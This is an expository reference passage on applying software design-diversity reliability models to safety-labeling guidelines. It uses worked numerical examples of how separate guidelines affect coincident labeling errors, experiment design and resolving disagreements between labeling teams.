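The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and two teams can then make fewer coincident errors than if their errors were independent. Bishop reports an example from tests of early versions of the PODS programs. Certain faults in one program could only produce a wrong "1", and the matching faults in the other could only produce a wrong "0", so these faults never made both programs wrong on the same input. Two guidelines would likewise never be wrong on the same message if one erred only by flagging harmless messages and the other only by passing harmful ones.

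Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They still expect different methods to help, as a line of algebra shows:

E[θ_A × θ_B] = ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) − ½E[(θ_A − θ_B)²]

The first term on the right is the average rate of coincident errors for two pairs of teams, one pair using only method A and the other only method B. The last term can only lower that rate, so a mixed pair, with one team using each method, does at least as well as the average, and better if the methods differ in which items they make hard. A mixed pair can still do worse than two teams that both use the better method, which is why Littlewood and colleagues warn against choosing a poor method merely because it is different.

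### Adding the guideline

None of these papers is about labeling, and the extension to guidelines below is original to this reference. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) used the same algebra to compare debugging a pair of programs with one shared set of tests against debugging each program with its own set. Here a guideline takes the place of a set of tests.

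Let t(x, g) be the chance that a team using guideline g mislabels item x, judged by the purpose standard. Suppose competent authors could write many different guidelines for the same purpose, and the developer gets one at random. Suppose also that two teams err independently once the item and the guideline are fixed. This second assumption rules out a shared lead or quiz, unless the guideline is taken to include everything the teams learn from them.

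If both teams use guideline g, they both mislabel item x with probability t(x, g)². Averaging over items and guidelines gives

P(both wrong, shared guideline) = E[t(x, g)²]

If each team has its own guideline, g for one and h for the other, they both mislabel x with probability t(x, g) × t(x, h). The developer draws g and h separately, so the average of this product is the product of the averages. Write m(x) for the average of t(x, g) over all the guidelines. Then

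P(both wrong, separate guidelines) = E[m(x)²]

The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance. For a single item, this means that

average of t(x, g)² over guidelines = m(x)² + variance of t(x, g) over guidelines

Subtracting the separate case from the shared case leaves only the variance:

P(both wrong, shared) − P(both wrong, separate) = E[Var_g t(x, g)]

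A second guideline reduces the rate of coincident errors by the variance of t across guidelines, averaged over all items. An item contributes to this reduction only if t, a team's chance of getting it wrong, depends on the guideline. Labelers would struggle with the paracetamol answer under any guideline, so its variance is close to zero. The rent collector's message has a large variance if some guideline authors would require a name and others would not. A mistake in the content policy contributes nothing if every author copies it into their guideline.

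Popov and Littlewood suggest, without working it out, that their approach could also model a clarification sent to every team or a wrong instruction about an ambiguity. In labeling, such a message makes t the same for both teams on the items it covers, so a second guideline no longer reduces coincident errors on those items.

### Ten thousand items

The following numbers are invented. Teams A and B both label the same 10,000 items, of four kinds.

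| Kind of item | Number | Chance that a team is wrong | Errors per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Hard | 600 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Ambiguous | 300 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 150 on average |
| Under a policy mistake | 100 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 515 |

An ambiguous item has a 0.9 chance of a wrong label if the guideline's author resolves the ambiguity incorrectly and a 0.1 chance if the author resolves it correctly. Both outcomes are equally likely for each author. The policy mistake appears in every guideline.

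Each team gets 5.15% of the items wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10,000 × 0.0515² = 26.5 items. The actual number depends on the guidelines.

| Kind of item | Shared guideline | Separate guidelines | Guidelines that always differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Ambiguous | 123 | 75 | 27 |
| Under a policy mistake | 90 | 90 | 90 |
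| Both teams wrong | 268 | 220 | 172 |

Three rows are the same in every column, because the guideline makes no difference to those items. For the hard items, for example, the calculation is 600 × 0.3² = 54. Only the ambiguous items change:

- With a shared guideline, both teams have a 0.9 chance of error on half of these items and a 0.1 chance on the other half, so both are wrong on 300 × (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) = 123.
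- With separate guidelines, each team's average chance of error is 0.5 whatever the other team's guideline says, so both are wrong on 300 × 0.5² = 75.
- If the two guidelines settle every ambiguity in opposite ways, one team always has a 0.9 chance of error and the other a 0.1 chance, so both are wrong on 300 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 27.

Separate guidelines reduce the shared errors by 48 items, or 18%. The variance formula gives the same answer. On an ambiguous item, t is always 0.4 away from its average of 0.5, so its variance is 0.4² = 0.16, and 300 × 0.16 = 48.

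Of the 268 shared errors, 26.5 would occur if errors were independent, 193.6 come from differences between items that remain under any guideline, and the other 48 come from differences between guidelines. A second guideline removes only those 48. D is 10.1 with a shared guideline and still 6.5 even if the two guidelines always differ. Guidelines written separately will not always differ, so reaching 6.5 would require someone to compare the drafts or tell the writers which readings to choose.

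With the second guideline, each team still gets 515 items wrong, but they share fewer errors, so the number of items that exactly one team gets wrong rises from 494 to 590. Since either filter can stop an exchange, fewer harmful exchanges will get through, but more tenants will have ordinary letters blocked.

### Other mixtures

The 48 depends on the invented numbers. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

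| Change | Both wrong, shared guideline | Both wrong, separate guidelines | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 268 | 220 | 48 |
| The ambiguous items become routine | 145 | 145 | 0 |
| 900 items are ambiguous and 8,400 routine | 514 | 370 | 144 |
| Nine authors in ten settle ambiguities the wrong way | 364 | 347 | 17 |
| Nine authors in ten settle them the right way | 172 | 155 | 17 |
| Only half of the guidelines contain the policy mistake | 223 | 155 | 68 |

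In the last row, teams whose guideline is free of the mistake get those items wrong 5% of the time.

The fourth row is the most worrying for a developer. When most authors share a misreading, the second guideline prevents only 17 of 364 errors, even though ambiguity causes the most shared errors in this case.

The last row shows what the developer might gain if guideline authors worked from a statement of the harm to prevent instead of the content policy. Some of them might then avoid the policy's mistake.

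Spending the money in other ways can prevent as many coincident errors as a second guideline. In the original mixture, suppose one team brings in specialists, such as a pharmacist, who get only 5% of the hard items wrong. Both teams are then wrong on 600 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 9 of these items instead of 54, which is 45 fewer. Correcting the policy mistake would prevent about 90 coincident errors.

The developer could also spend the money on improving the first guideline. If one shared guideline settles each ambiguity correctly with probability 0.7, both teams are wrong on 300 × (0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 75 ambiguous items, the same number as with two separate guidelines that are each right half the time. So if an expert review would raise the first guideline's chance of being right from 50% to more than 70%, the review is a better use of the money. It would also reduce the number of errors each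 team makes, which a second guideline doesn't do. Popov and Littlewood similarly argue that when tests are expensive to write but cheap to run, running both sets on both programs may be better than keeping the sets separate, although it makes the programs more alike.

These figures assume that either filter can stop an exchange. A majority vote changes the result. Eckhardt and Lee show that when more than half of the programs fail on an input, adding versions to the vote makes the outcome worse. Suppose three teams vote on the 300 ambiguous items, and nine in ten guideline authors would settle each one the wrong way. The vote is wrong on 263 items on average with one shared guideline and on 274 with three separate guidelines. A shared guideline has a one in ten chance of being right on an item, while at least two of three separate guidelines will seldom be right on it. Littlewood and colleagues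 warn that using different methods can make a majority vote of three programs less reliable.

Littlewood and Miller found that in systems where one correct version is enough, a developer with fewer methods than teams should spread the methods as evenly as possible, all else being equal. With five teams and three guidelines, two of the guidelines would go to two teams each and the third to one team.

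### Errors hidden by other categories

Most safety labels follow the rule that an item is harmful if any category applies. This rule can produce coincident errors even when two teams' judgments about each category are independent. Bishop found the same effect in software. Researchers had switched on faults in the PODS programs two at a time and measured D for each pair. Many pairs had almost the same high value of D, although the faults had little in common.

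The cause was an OR gate, which outputs "yes" if at least one of its inputs is "yes". An error in one input doesn't affect the output when another input is "yes". The errors in both programs could only show when all the other conditions were "no", and this happened on the same test cases for both.

A false alarm can make the final label wrong only when the item is actually safe. Suppose a tenant's message threatens the landlord, and a labeler on Team A also wrongly marks it as fraud. The final label is still correct because the message is harmful anyway. If the labeler wrongly marks a polite letter about a deposit as fraud, the final label is wrong.

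Let P₀ be the share of items that are truly safe. Suppose Team A wrongly marks some category on a fraction a of items and Team B on a fraction b, independently of each other and of the item. Only the safe items can show these errors, so Team A's error rate is P₀a, Team B's is P₀b, and both are wrong on P₀ab. The dependency factor is

D = P₀ab / (P₀a × P₀b) = 1/P₀

Neither a nor b appears in the result. Training both teams to make half as many mistakes would leave D unchanged.

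For example, suppose 5,000 of 10,000 items are truly safe and each team independently flags 4% of the safe ones as unsafe. Each team then mislabels 200 safe items, or 2% of the total, and both mislabel 5,000 × 0.04² = 8. The product rule predicts 10,000 × 0.02² = 4, so D is 8/4 = 2. If only 1,000 items were truly safe, D would be 10. In ordinary chatbot traffic, where nearly everything is safe, D would be close to 1.

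Misses work in a similar way. A labeler who overlooks a threat produces a wrong label only if no other category applies, so most misses that cause wrong labels fall on items that fit exactly one category. If a tenth of the items fit exactly one category, independent misses will give a D of about 10.

In terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model, the any-category rule makes θ vary between items that are equally hard to judge. A second guideline can't remove this effect if it keeps the rule. The developer can calculate D separately for safe and harmful items to avoid mistaking the effect for a fault in the guideline. In the example, D among the 5,000 safe items is exactly 1. Asking labelers for a verdict on every category also helps, because it records errors that don't show in the final label.

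Masking may have contributed to the best-known result on coincident failures, from Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their specification contains many OR conditions, and Bishop reports that masking could raise D by a factor of 10 to 100 in this case. Bishop also suggests that the experiment may be something of a worst case.

### Testing it with several guidelines

A developer would have to measure how much t varies between real guidelines, using several guidelines and at least two teams on each, because no formula gives this value.

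Suppose six authors each write a guideline from the same statement of the harm, without seeing each other's drafts. The developer randomly divides the labelers into 12 teams, randomly assigns two teams to each guideline, and has every team label the same sample. Each team has its own lead. When someone asks a question about a guideline, the answer goes only to the two teams that use it. The teams should also take different qualifying quizzes, for the same reason that Knight and Leveson gave each program a different acceptance test.

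Twelve teams form 66 pairs. Both teams have the same guideline in six of these pairs and different guidelines in the other 60. In the worked example, the six pairs average 268 coincident errors, which estimates the result of sharing a guideline, and the 60 pairs average 220, which estimates the result of using separate ones. Each team appears once among the six pairs and ten times among the 60, so a careless team or a bad guideline raises both averages, and its effect largely cancels out of the difference.

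A smaller experiment could easily mislead. Suppose all 300 ambiguous items in the example depend on the meaning of one phrase, such as "identifiable person". A developer gives one pair of teams a shared guideline and each team in a second pair its own guideline, then compares the pairs. Ignoring random slips, the first pair shares 388 errors if its guideline defines the phrase wrongly and 148 if it defines it correctly. The second pair shares 388 if both its guidelines are wrong, 148 if both are right, and 172 if they differ. Each pair has fewer shared errors than the other 37.5% of the time, and they tie in the remaining 25%.

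Putting two teams on each of two guidelines is better, but the measured reduction would be 0 if both guidelines define the phrase the same way and 96 if they don't. It could not equal the average reduction of 48. With six guidelines, the measured reduction is usually close to the average.

| How the six guidelines settle the phrase | Chance | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| Three one way, three the other | 31% | 58 |
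| Four one way, two the other | 47% | 51 |
| Five one way, one the other | 19% | 32 |
| All the same way | 3% | 0 |

If the ambiguous items depend on many phrases instead of one, luck matters less and fewer guidelines are enough. The developer won't know in advance how many phrases the items depend on. Eckhardt and Lee make the same point about programs, comparing a judgment based on one pair to calling a coin biased after it lands heads twice.

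The developer can check whether a measured reduction in coincident errors is due to chance by comparing the real pairing of teams with every other possible pairing. If the guidelines made no difference, the real pairing would be no more likely than any other to have the most coincident errors. Twelve teams can form six pairs in 10,395 ways, but four teams can form two pairs in only three, so with four teams even the most favorable result would happen by chance one time in three. Labeling more items wouldn't help, because the number of pairings depends only on the number of teams.

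### Choosing the reference labels

The saving itself can be measured without any reference labels. When there are only two possible labels, two teams disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so

items both get wrong = ½(errors of A + errors of B − disagreements)

Every team counts equally in both averages, so the error terms cancel when the developer subtracts one average from the other. The reduction in coincident errors is therefore half the difference in disagreements. In the example, teams with different guidelines disagree on 590 items and teams with the same guideline disagree on 494, so the reduction is 48. A developer can start by counting disagreements, which doesn't require paying for reference labels. If teams with different guidelines disagree no more than teams with the same one, the second guideline is not reducing coincident errors.

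The reference labels are needed to tell how many coincident errors remain and which of them are harmful exchanges that both filters would miss. In the table of mixtures, a second guideline reduces coincident errors by 17 whether nine in ten authors are right or nine in ten are wrong, but 155 errors remain in the first case and 347 in the second.

The reference labels shouldn't come from any of the six guidelines. If the developer treated one author's guideline as the standard, the two teams using it would look more accurate than the others, and its mistakes would count as correct. A majority vote of the 12 teams would be no better, because a misreading shared by most teams would become the reference.

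People who know the type of harm well should label the items according to the developer's purpose, without seeing any guideline or any team's labels. For items about tenants and landlords, they might include a housing adviser and a police officer who deals with threats. At least two of them should judge each item separately. If they still disagree after discussing an item, the developer can calculate the results once with each label to see whether the choice changes them.

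Reviewers should see a random sample of the items on which every team agrees, as well as the items on which the teams disagree. Of the 100 items under the policy mistake, all 12 teams would give the same wrong label on about 54 (100 × 0.95¹²). Reviewers would miss these errors if, to save money, they saw only the disagreements. If they label one in five of the agreed items, each error they find represents about five in the full set.

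If the reviewers and all six authors share a mistaken idea of the harm, the measured reduction in coincident errors will stay the same, but the estimate of how many remain will be too low.

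## Whether independent guidelines are forced diversity

The six authors in that experiment would each write a guideline from the same statement of the harm, without seeing each other's drafts. Software researchers distinguish differences that arise by chance from differences that somebody imposes, and they have separate results about each. The differences among the six guidelines would arise by chance among the authors but be imposed on the labelers.

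### Natural and forced diversity

Popov and Littlewood call diversity natural when teams have "a free hand" to write their programs separately, and forced when "a higher design authority" requires them to work differently, for example in different programming languages. According to Littlewood and colleagues, developers who rely on natural diversity hope that random variation between people will prevent identical mistakes, while those who force diversity vary the working conditions on purpose.

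Under forced diversity, each method has its own difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller treat a method as a sequence of decisions and show that different decisions make different behavior likely. A labeling guideline is also a sequence of decisions. Before labeling starts, its writer has decided whether a threat must name someone to count, whether fiction is exempt and how to treat translations.

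A second guideline is forced diversity for the labelers, because Team B has to follow decisions that differ from Team A's, but it is natural diversity for the guideline writers if they had the same brief and were free to make their own decisions.

| What the developer does | Difference between authors | Difference between labeling teams |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both teams one guideline | None, since there is one author | Natural |
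| Gives two authors the same brief, and each team one of their guidelines | Natural | Forced, but nobody chose where the guidelines differ |
| Tells one author to define threats by what the sender intends, and the other by what the recipient would fear | Forced | Forced, at a point the developer chose |

Independent guidelines normally belong in the middle row. The developer separates the teams but leaves to chance how much their guidelines differ. Two authors might make the same decision on every point that matters, and the developer would then have paid for two guidelines that are effectively the same.

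Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures*, extended the earlier models to teams that don't work in complete isolation. They use the term common influence for anything uncertain that affects both teams, such as the wording of the specification, a later correction to it or a shared set of tests. With common influences, the probability that both programs fail has three parts:

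P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + E[Cov_c(θ_A, θ_B)]

The first two terms come from Littlewood and Miller's formula, and the last is new. For each input, Cov_c measures whether the common influences that make one team more likely to fail also make the other more likely to fail, across the different ways the project could have gone. E averages this over the inputs. The guideline that Teams A and B share is one such influence, and the last term accounts for the 48 shared errors that separate guidelines removed in the worked example.

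Salako and Strigini prove that when both teams work in the same way, a developer can remove this term by replacing the common influence with two separate ones drawn from the same distribution. On average, the teams then fail together no more often than before. Salako and Strigini call this decoupling. Giving the same brief to two authors is a form of decoupling, so the proof covers the middle row of the table.

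The bottom row needs a different result, which Salako and Strigini call diversification. When teams are isolated, mixing two equally good methods never makes a pair worse on average. They show that this still holds when the teams share influences, which for labelers might include a trainer.

The decoupling result assumes that everything else stays unchanged, but a developer who splits one drafting budget between two hurried writers will probably get two worse guidelines. In the worked example, the advantage disappears if haste cuts each writer's chance of settling an ambiguity correctly from 50% to about 32%. The diversification result assumes two methods of similar quality, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that developers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of their methods. Neither result gives the size of the improvement, which could be zero.

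### Degrees of separation

Developers could describe several arrangements as "two guidelines", and these arrangements leave very different things in common.

| Arrangement | What the two guidelines still share | An error it could keep from being shared |
|---|---|---|
| One text in two wordings | Every decision | A misreading of one phrase |
| One author, several notations | The author's idea of every rule | A gap that only one notation makes obvious |
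| Separate authors, one taxonomy | The categories, and any harm they leave out | A bad exception that only one author writes |
| Separate authors, a description of the harm only | The description, and whatever the authors both take for granted | A missing category |
| Guidelines that ask different questions | The purpose, and the limits of the labelers | A mistake that one question invites |

Paraphrasing a policy can make the teams' labels differ more than one might expect. If Team A reads "an identifiable person" and Team B reads "a person whom someone could pick out", Team B may well flag the message about whoever comes for the rent when Team A does not. The CoPE team paraphrased its policies to find such phrases. But a faithful paraphrase of the clause about locked doors keeps the clause's mistake and still bans the advice to the mother.

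In 1983, John Kelly and Avizienis published an experiment in which UCLA programmers wrote 18 programs from three specifications of the same problem. One specification was in English, one was in PDL, a language for describing program designs, and one was in OBJ, a formal specification language. Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults. Knight and Leveson object that one person wrote all three specifications, "so independence was syntactic only".

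The failure rates are weak evidence about the value of the three notations. According to a table in Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics, the programs failed on an average of 27% of 100 inputs, while groups of three failed on 20%. If programs with that failure rate failed independently, a majority of three would fail on 3 × 0.27² × 0.73 + 0.27³, or about 18% of inputs, so the groups did nearly as well as independence would allow. But nobody tested the programs for independence, and Knight and Leveson suspect that the inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. A single average for groups of three also can't show whether groups that mixed specifications did better than groups that shared one.

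Notation seems to affect what programmers write. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity*, McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly (1992) examined nine versions of a communication protocol that programmers had created using three formal languages. They cite experimental evidence that a language's syntax and semantics can greatly affect the program. Bishop concludes from several experiments that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by gaps and ambiguities.

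The labeling counterpart would be one author who writes a guideline first as prose and then as a decision tree. The tree needs a branch for messages that don't name the target, so drawing it might make the author notice that the prose doesn't cover them. But if the author believes a threat has to state an intention, both versions will require it.

### One requirement above two methods

Seven of the nine N-version experiments in Bishop's review used a single specification. The exceptions are Kelly and Avizienis's experiment and the Project on Diverse Software (PODS). In PODS, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor when its power rose too high, and Bishop's table lists two specifications for the three programs. *PODS* (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1986) lists evaluating a specification language, X-SPEX, as one of the project's aims.

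After the teams had developed and tested their programs separately, the researchers ran them against each other. Every fault they found came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements specification, not from design. Five faults appeared in one program only, because the programmers had interpreted the specification differently, and two appeared in two programs.

The project's summary describes the programs as written "to the same requirement", and Bishop traces the faults to the requirements specification, in the singular. Both specification methods therefore seem to have started from one requirement. If so, changing the method could make a gap in the requirement easier or harder to notice, but could not fill it.

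The five single faults are encouraging because they show that people who find the same gap often fill it differently, even without a second source document. But the comparison could not have revealed a gap that all three teams filled in the same wrong way. It also can't show whether the second specification method helped, since the teams differed in other ways.

Neither experiment covers writers who start from only a description of the harm. Littlewood and colleagues mention this option for software, where teams can derive different formal specifications from higher-level, usually less formal requirements. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that came closer to it. The project team wrote two independent specifications in a formal language, checked mathematically whether they were consistent, and repaired the faults before anyone wrote a program. The second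 specification improved the first, but the two no longer contradicted each other by the time programming began.

A description for the labeling teams might read, "People should be able to rent and let homes without anyone frightening them, hurting them or driving them out, and ordinary disputes should go through." One author might turn this into a list of forbidden messages. Another might start with the ways a landlord can make a flat unlivable, and only that author would be likely to catch the heating schedule.

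### Guidelines that ask different questions

Safety engineers often separate their systems further through functional diversity. Littlewood and colleagues define it as providing one critical function through several subsystems that differ as much as possible in their principles of action, inputs and technology. An aircraft, for example, can carry instruments that estimate its speed or altitude using different physical principles.

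Salako and Strigini model a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut down a plant. The channels can read the same physical variables or different ones. In a reactor, one channel might measure the temperature and the other the pressure. If an accident raises both, each channel can detect it from its own variable, and a mistake in the temperature calculation does not affect the pressure calculation.

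Teams A and B could work in a similar way. Team A sees requests, so its guideline could tell labelers to answer "What does the user want to happen to another person?" Team B sees answers, so its guideline could use the question "What would happen to someone if the user did everything the answer describes?" Both teams would probably flag the landlord's heating schedule, even if no guideline author had thought of harassment through household devices.

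Different questions might even help with some hard items, such as the paracetamol answer. A labeler who has to work out what would happen to a tenant who followed the whole answer has a reason to add up the paracetamol in the sachet and the tablets.

Engineers recommend functional diversity to keep sensors and other physical parts from failing together. Littlewood and colleagues argue that this reason does not extend to design faults in the programs that process the readings. They treat functional diversity as a kind of forced diversity and ask for positive evidence for any claim that failures are only weakly correlated.

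Bishop's account of the NASA experiment gives one reason for their caution. Two different faults in the part of the program that detects broken sensors tended to cause failures at the same moments, when a sensor's status changed. Similarly, labelers using either guideline could miss the tenant who asks about security cameras and later invites his landlord to the park. They have to connect messages that are far apart, whether they are thinking about his wishes or about the consequences.

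Ideally, items that are hard under one guideline would be easy under the other, but the software data give little reason to expect this. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions for two experiments. It was positive for the Knight and Leveson programs and negative for an experiment in which researchers had planted errors, a case that Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

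Their practical advice is to choose methods that are equally good on average but strong on different classes of input. A labeling developer could look for such a pair by trying both guidelines on the same sample and comparing their errors separately for threats, medical advice and long conversations.

### Errors that come from wording

The argument for independent guidelines has four premises:

1. The teams share errors because of wording that would differ between drafts.
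2. The authors do not rely on the same sources, earlier guidelines or drafting model.
3. Both guidelines aim at the same requirement.
4. Later clarifications do not merge them.

Software research supports the premise that wording can cause shared errors when the specification is rough. Every fault found in PODS came from the requirements, and the only two difficult shared faults in *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* came from ambiguities in the specification.

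The support is weaker when someone has already corrected the text. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked from a corrected specification, and their programs still failed on the same inputs. When a questionnaire asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, their answers were "surprisingly similar". A second specification author would have described the same geometry in different words, and the programmers would presumably have struggled with the same parts.

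The drafts' wording also has to differ in the right places. Two authors will probably fill a gap the same way if the answer is obvious, as most of the NASA programmers did with the broken sensors. They are more likely to differ on what makes a person identifiable.

The premise probably becomes less true as a guideline ages. Each round of questions and corrections removes some wording errors, but the hard items remain. A developer would therefore gain most from a second guideline in a new area of harm, where nobody has yet found the ambiguous phrases.

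### What the authors read

People who write guidelines separately can still draw on the same sources. Knight and Leveson let their programmers consult any reference work, reasoning that separate companies would also use the same ones. Guideline writers who want a template will probably turn to a published taxonomy, and several of these derive from the MLCommons hazards. If two writers copy the same definition of a violent threat, their guidelines will share its faults.

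Similar education can have the same effect without any copying. Salako and Strigini describe developers from similar schools who share "mental blind spots", which they model as items that are hard for everyone. Even if a developer truthfully reports that its two guideline writers never communicated, both drafts could still omit household devices.

Language models can link guidelines more directly. Shape of Code notes that they have greatly reduced the cost of producing many versions of a program, and they could do the same for guidelines. A developer could ask one model for ten drafts in an afternoon. But Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from one model tend to fail together, and ten guidelines from one model may be just as alike. Two guideline writers can also create this link by accident if they each ask the same assistant for a first draft and then edit it.

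This premise is easier to defend when the developer chooses authors for their differences. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that teams could fill the same role with people who have different strengths. They admit this is hard to arrange, but they think it is justified to have people with different expertise review requirements. A housing adviser would probably think first of lockouts and cut-off heating, while a police officer would probably think first of stalking and assault.

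The developer can also force the difference by giving each author different material. One might receive case files from a tenants' charity and no existing taxonomy, while the other receives police guidance on threats. If the developer asks both to list everything they consult, including any prompts they give to a model, it can check afterwards how much their sources overlapped.

### Aiming at the same requirement

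Both guidelines have to serve the same purpose, or a difference between the teams' labels would not show that either label was wrong. Suppose one author understands the harm as violence between landlords and tenants, and the other as anything that makes people leave their homes. The second guideline might lead Team B to flag a lawful eviction notice. Team B would have followed its guideline correctly, but the developer would count a difference in purpose as an error.

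The document that states the common purpose also limits what separation can achieve, as the PODS faults show. If its statement of harm doesn't cover the landlord's conduct, both guidelines may leave it out.

This premise also fits guidelines less well than programs. Two programs can use entirely different calculations and still give the same output for every input. A guideline is itself the rule that assigns labels, so two equivalent guidelines would call for the same label every time, and the second would help only where labelers misapply the rule. Bishop worries that diverse specifications may not be equivalent, and he expects projects to use a single good specification method unless someone can show mathematically that the diverse ones match. For guidelines, a perfect match would remove most of the benefit of having more than one.

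Avizienis's advice for software has the same difficulty. He wanted the specification to state completely what the program must do without suggesting how, so that the teams could choose their own methods. The UCLA specification that Knight and Leveson criticized did not follow this advice. Where it gave an algorithm as a figure, programmers generally followed the figure from top to bottom.

In labeling, the definition of a threat is part of the "what", so a complete requirement would include it and both guideline authors would copy it. A looser requirement lets them make different decisions, but they could also end up writing guidelines for different purposes.

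Before paying for two drafts, a developer can check that both authors understand the purposes of the guidelines in the same way. Each author, working alone, labels 30 cases that ought to be clear, such as the locked-in toddler and a threat to break someone's arms, and a third person compares the answers. If the authors differ, the description of the harm needs more detail. The third person should revise it without showing either author the other's labels, because an author who sees them will probably write guidelines to match.

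### Clarifications after the drafts

Labelers will ask questions about both guidelines, and sending everyone the same reply removes a difference between the guidelines. Salako and Strigini include clarifications of the specification among the common influences in their model.

Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defense against mistakes in the requirements. Salako and Strigini consider this choice too all-or-nothing. They expect that a system built by teams with some communication could be better on average than one built by completely isolated teams or one with a single version.

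They have no general rule for when communication helps. That depends on how often communication removes an error and how often it gives both teams the same one. A labeling developer could adapt Avizienis's rules for isolating teams by giving each guideline its own coordinator. Messages to everyone would only correct the common requirement, for example by stating that threats to a landlord's children count.

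Without such rules, the guidelines would converge. If the developer sends out monthly replies that each settle 10% of the remaining differences, 28% are left after a year. Shared sources reduce the benefit too. In the worked example, if the authors' common reading leads them to the same decision on half of the ambiguities, the reduction in errors falls from 48 to 24, and after a year of such replies to about 7. The replies may lower the total number of errors, but a developer with one guideline could have sent them too.

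Someone who sees both drafts can also make them more different. Salako and Strigini suggest that managers could adjust one version during its development to keep it as different as possible from the other. If both drafts count a message as a threat only when it contains a name, the developer could ask just one author to reconsider. The authors still would not see each other's work, but the developer would now be forcing the difference. This suits cases where the right decision is unclear. When the developer knows that a definition is wrong, it makes sense to correct it in both guidelines.

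### Filters built on different taxonomies

Filters with different policies already exist because developers have written their own taxonomies. Comparing these filters on the same messages can show which harms one catches and another misses. This helps a buyer choose a pair, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of independent guidelines, because two companies' filters usually also differ in their underlying models, training data, labelers and blocking thresholds.

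Salako and Strigini discuss a similar problem with programs bought off the shelf. A manager who buys one of two programs instead of having the company write both can keep the same delays and budget cuts from affecting both. But the manager can't assume that the bought program otherwise resembles the one the company would have written, so the result about decoupling may not apply. If two companies' filters miss different threats, the reason may be that they use different taxonomies or that they use different models.

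A comparison also has to count the messages that both filters miss, since separate catch rates don't show how many misses they share. It needs reference labels based on the purpose rather than on either policy, because two filters can each apply their own policy correctly and still disagree, as they might about the ibuprofen answer.

Researchers sometimes convert datasets to a single taxonomy before comparing anything, as in the project that merged nine safety datasets under one list. Such a benchmark can show how well different filters apply one taxonomy, but the merged labels no longer show what each original taxonomy would have flagged.

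Models that read a policy from the prompt allow a better test, because the developer can change the policy without changing the model. Two models and two policies make four filters. The table gives invented results for 100 harmful exchanges, where each filter misses 20.

| What two filters share | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| Model and policy | 20 |
| Model only | 14 |
| Policy only | 11 |
| Neither | 7 |

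In this case a second policy reduces the shared misses from 20 to 14 when the model stays the same, and from 11 to 7 when the models differ. If the shared misses stayed at 11 when the models differ, a developer who already used two models would gain nothing from the second policy.

The developer could run this test on all the drafts before hiring any labelers, and give the two teams whichever pair of guidelines shared the fewest misses. The results might not fully carry over to people, because a tired or hurried labeler may skip a clause that a model would apply, and two models that learned from similar text may agree on a reading that human labelers would argue about.

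## When two guidelines disagree

Teams with separate guidelines disagree more often than teams that share one. In the worked example of 10,000 items, giving each team its own guideline raised disagreements from 494 to 590. To make use of a disagreement, the developer first has to find out what caused it.

### A slip, an unclear rule or two rules

Suppose Guideline A defines a threat by what the sender intends, Guideline B defines it by what the recipient would fear, and both exempt lawful warnings. Team A labeled each exchange below "acceptable", and Team B labeled each one "harmful".

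| What the chatbot wrote | Why the teams disagree |
|---|---|
| A tidied version of a tenant's four-page complaint, which promises on page three to break the landlord's arms | Team A's labeler skipped page three |
| "Return my deposit or I'll report your wiring to the council" | Neither guideline explains whether a warning is still lawful when the sender uses it to get money, and the teams guessed differently |
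| "I know what time you walk your dog" | The sender states no intention, so Guideline A allows the message, but most people would be frightened by it, so Guideline B forbids it |

Only the complaint involves a labeling mistake. The deposit message would probably divide labelers within either team. In the dog case, both teams applied clear rules correctly.

The labels are the same in all three cases, so the developer can't use them to tell which one occurred. The developer could instead show the exchange to ten new labelers, five with each guideline. If all ten call it harmful, Team A's labeler made a mistake. If labelers using the same guideline disagree, its wording is unclear. If the five with Guideline A all choose "acceptable" and the five with Guideline B all choose "harmful", the rules differ. The people who wrote the guidelines should also see the answers, since five labelers can agree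 on a reading that the writer never intended.

Collecting ten extra judgments for each of 590 items would be expensive, and most would reveal nothing about the guidelines. In the worked example, about 430 of the 590 disagreements are on routine or hard items, where labelers would make mistakes as often under any guideline. Only about 123 are on items where the two authors resolved an ambiguity differently. A developer who wants to find those should start with clusters, such as disagreements in which Team B's labelers keep citing the same clause.

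### Correct programs that disagree

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that correct programs can produce completely different outputs when they compare a calculated number with a threshold. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so two programs that calculate the same quantity in a different order can get slightly different results, which may fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

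The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* gives the example of an aircraft that changes its flight mode at a certain height, say 100 meters. If one program calculates 99.9999 and another 100.0001, both figures are accurate enough, but the programs enter different modes and may send very different commands. With a second threshold, three programs can follow three different paths. All three results may be acceptable, but none has a majority, so an N-version system can fail on an input that any one of its programs would have handled well.

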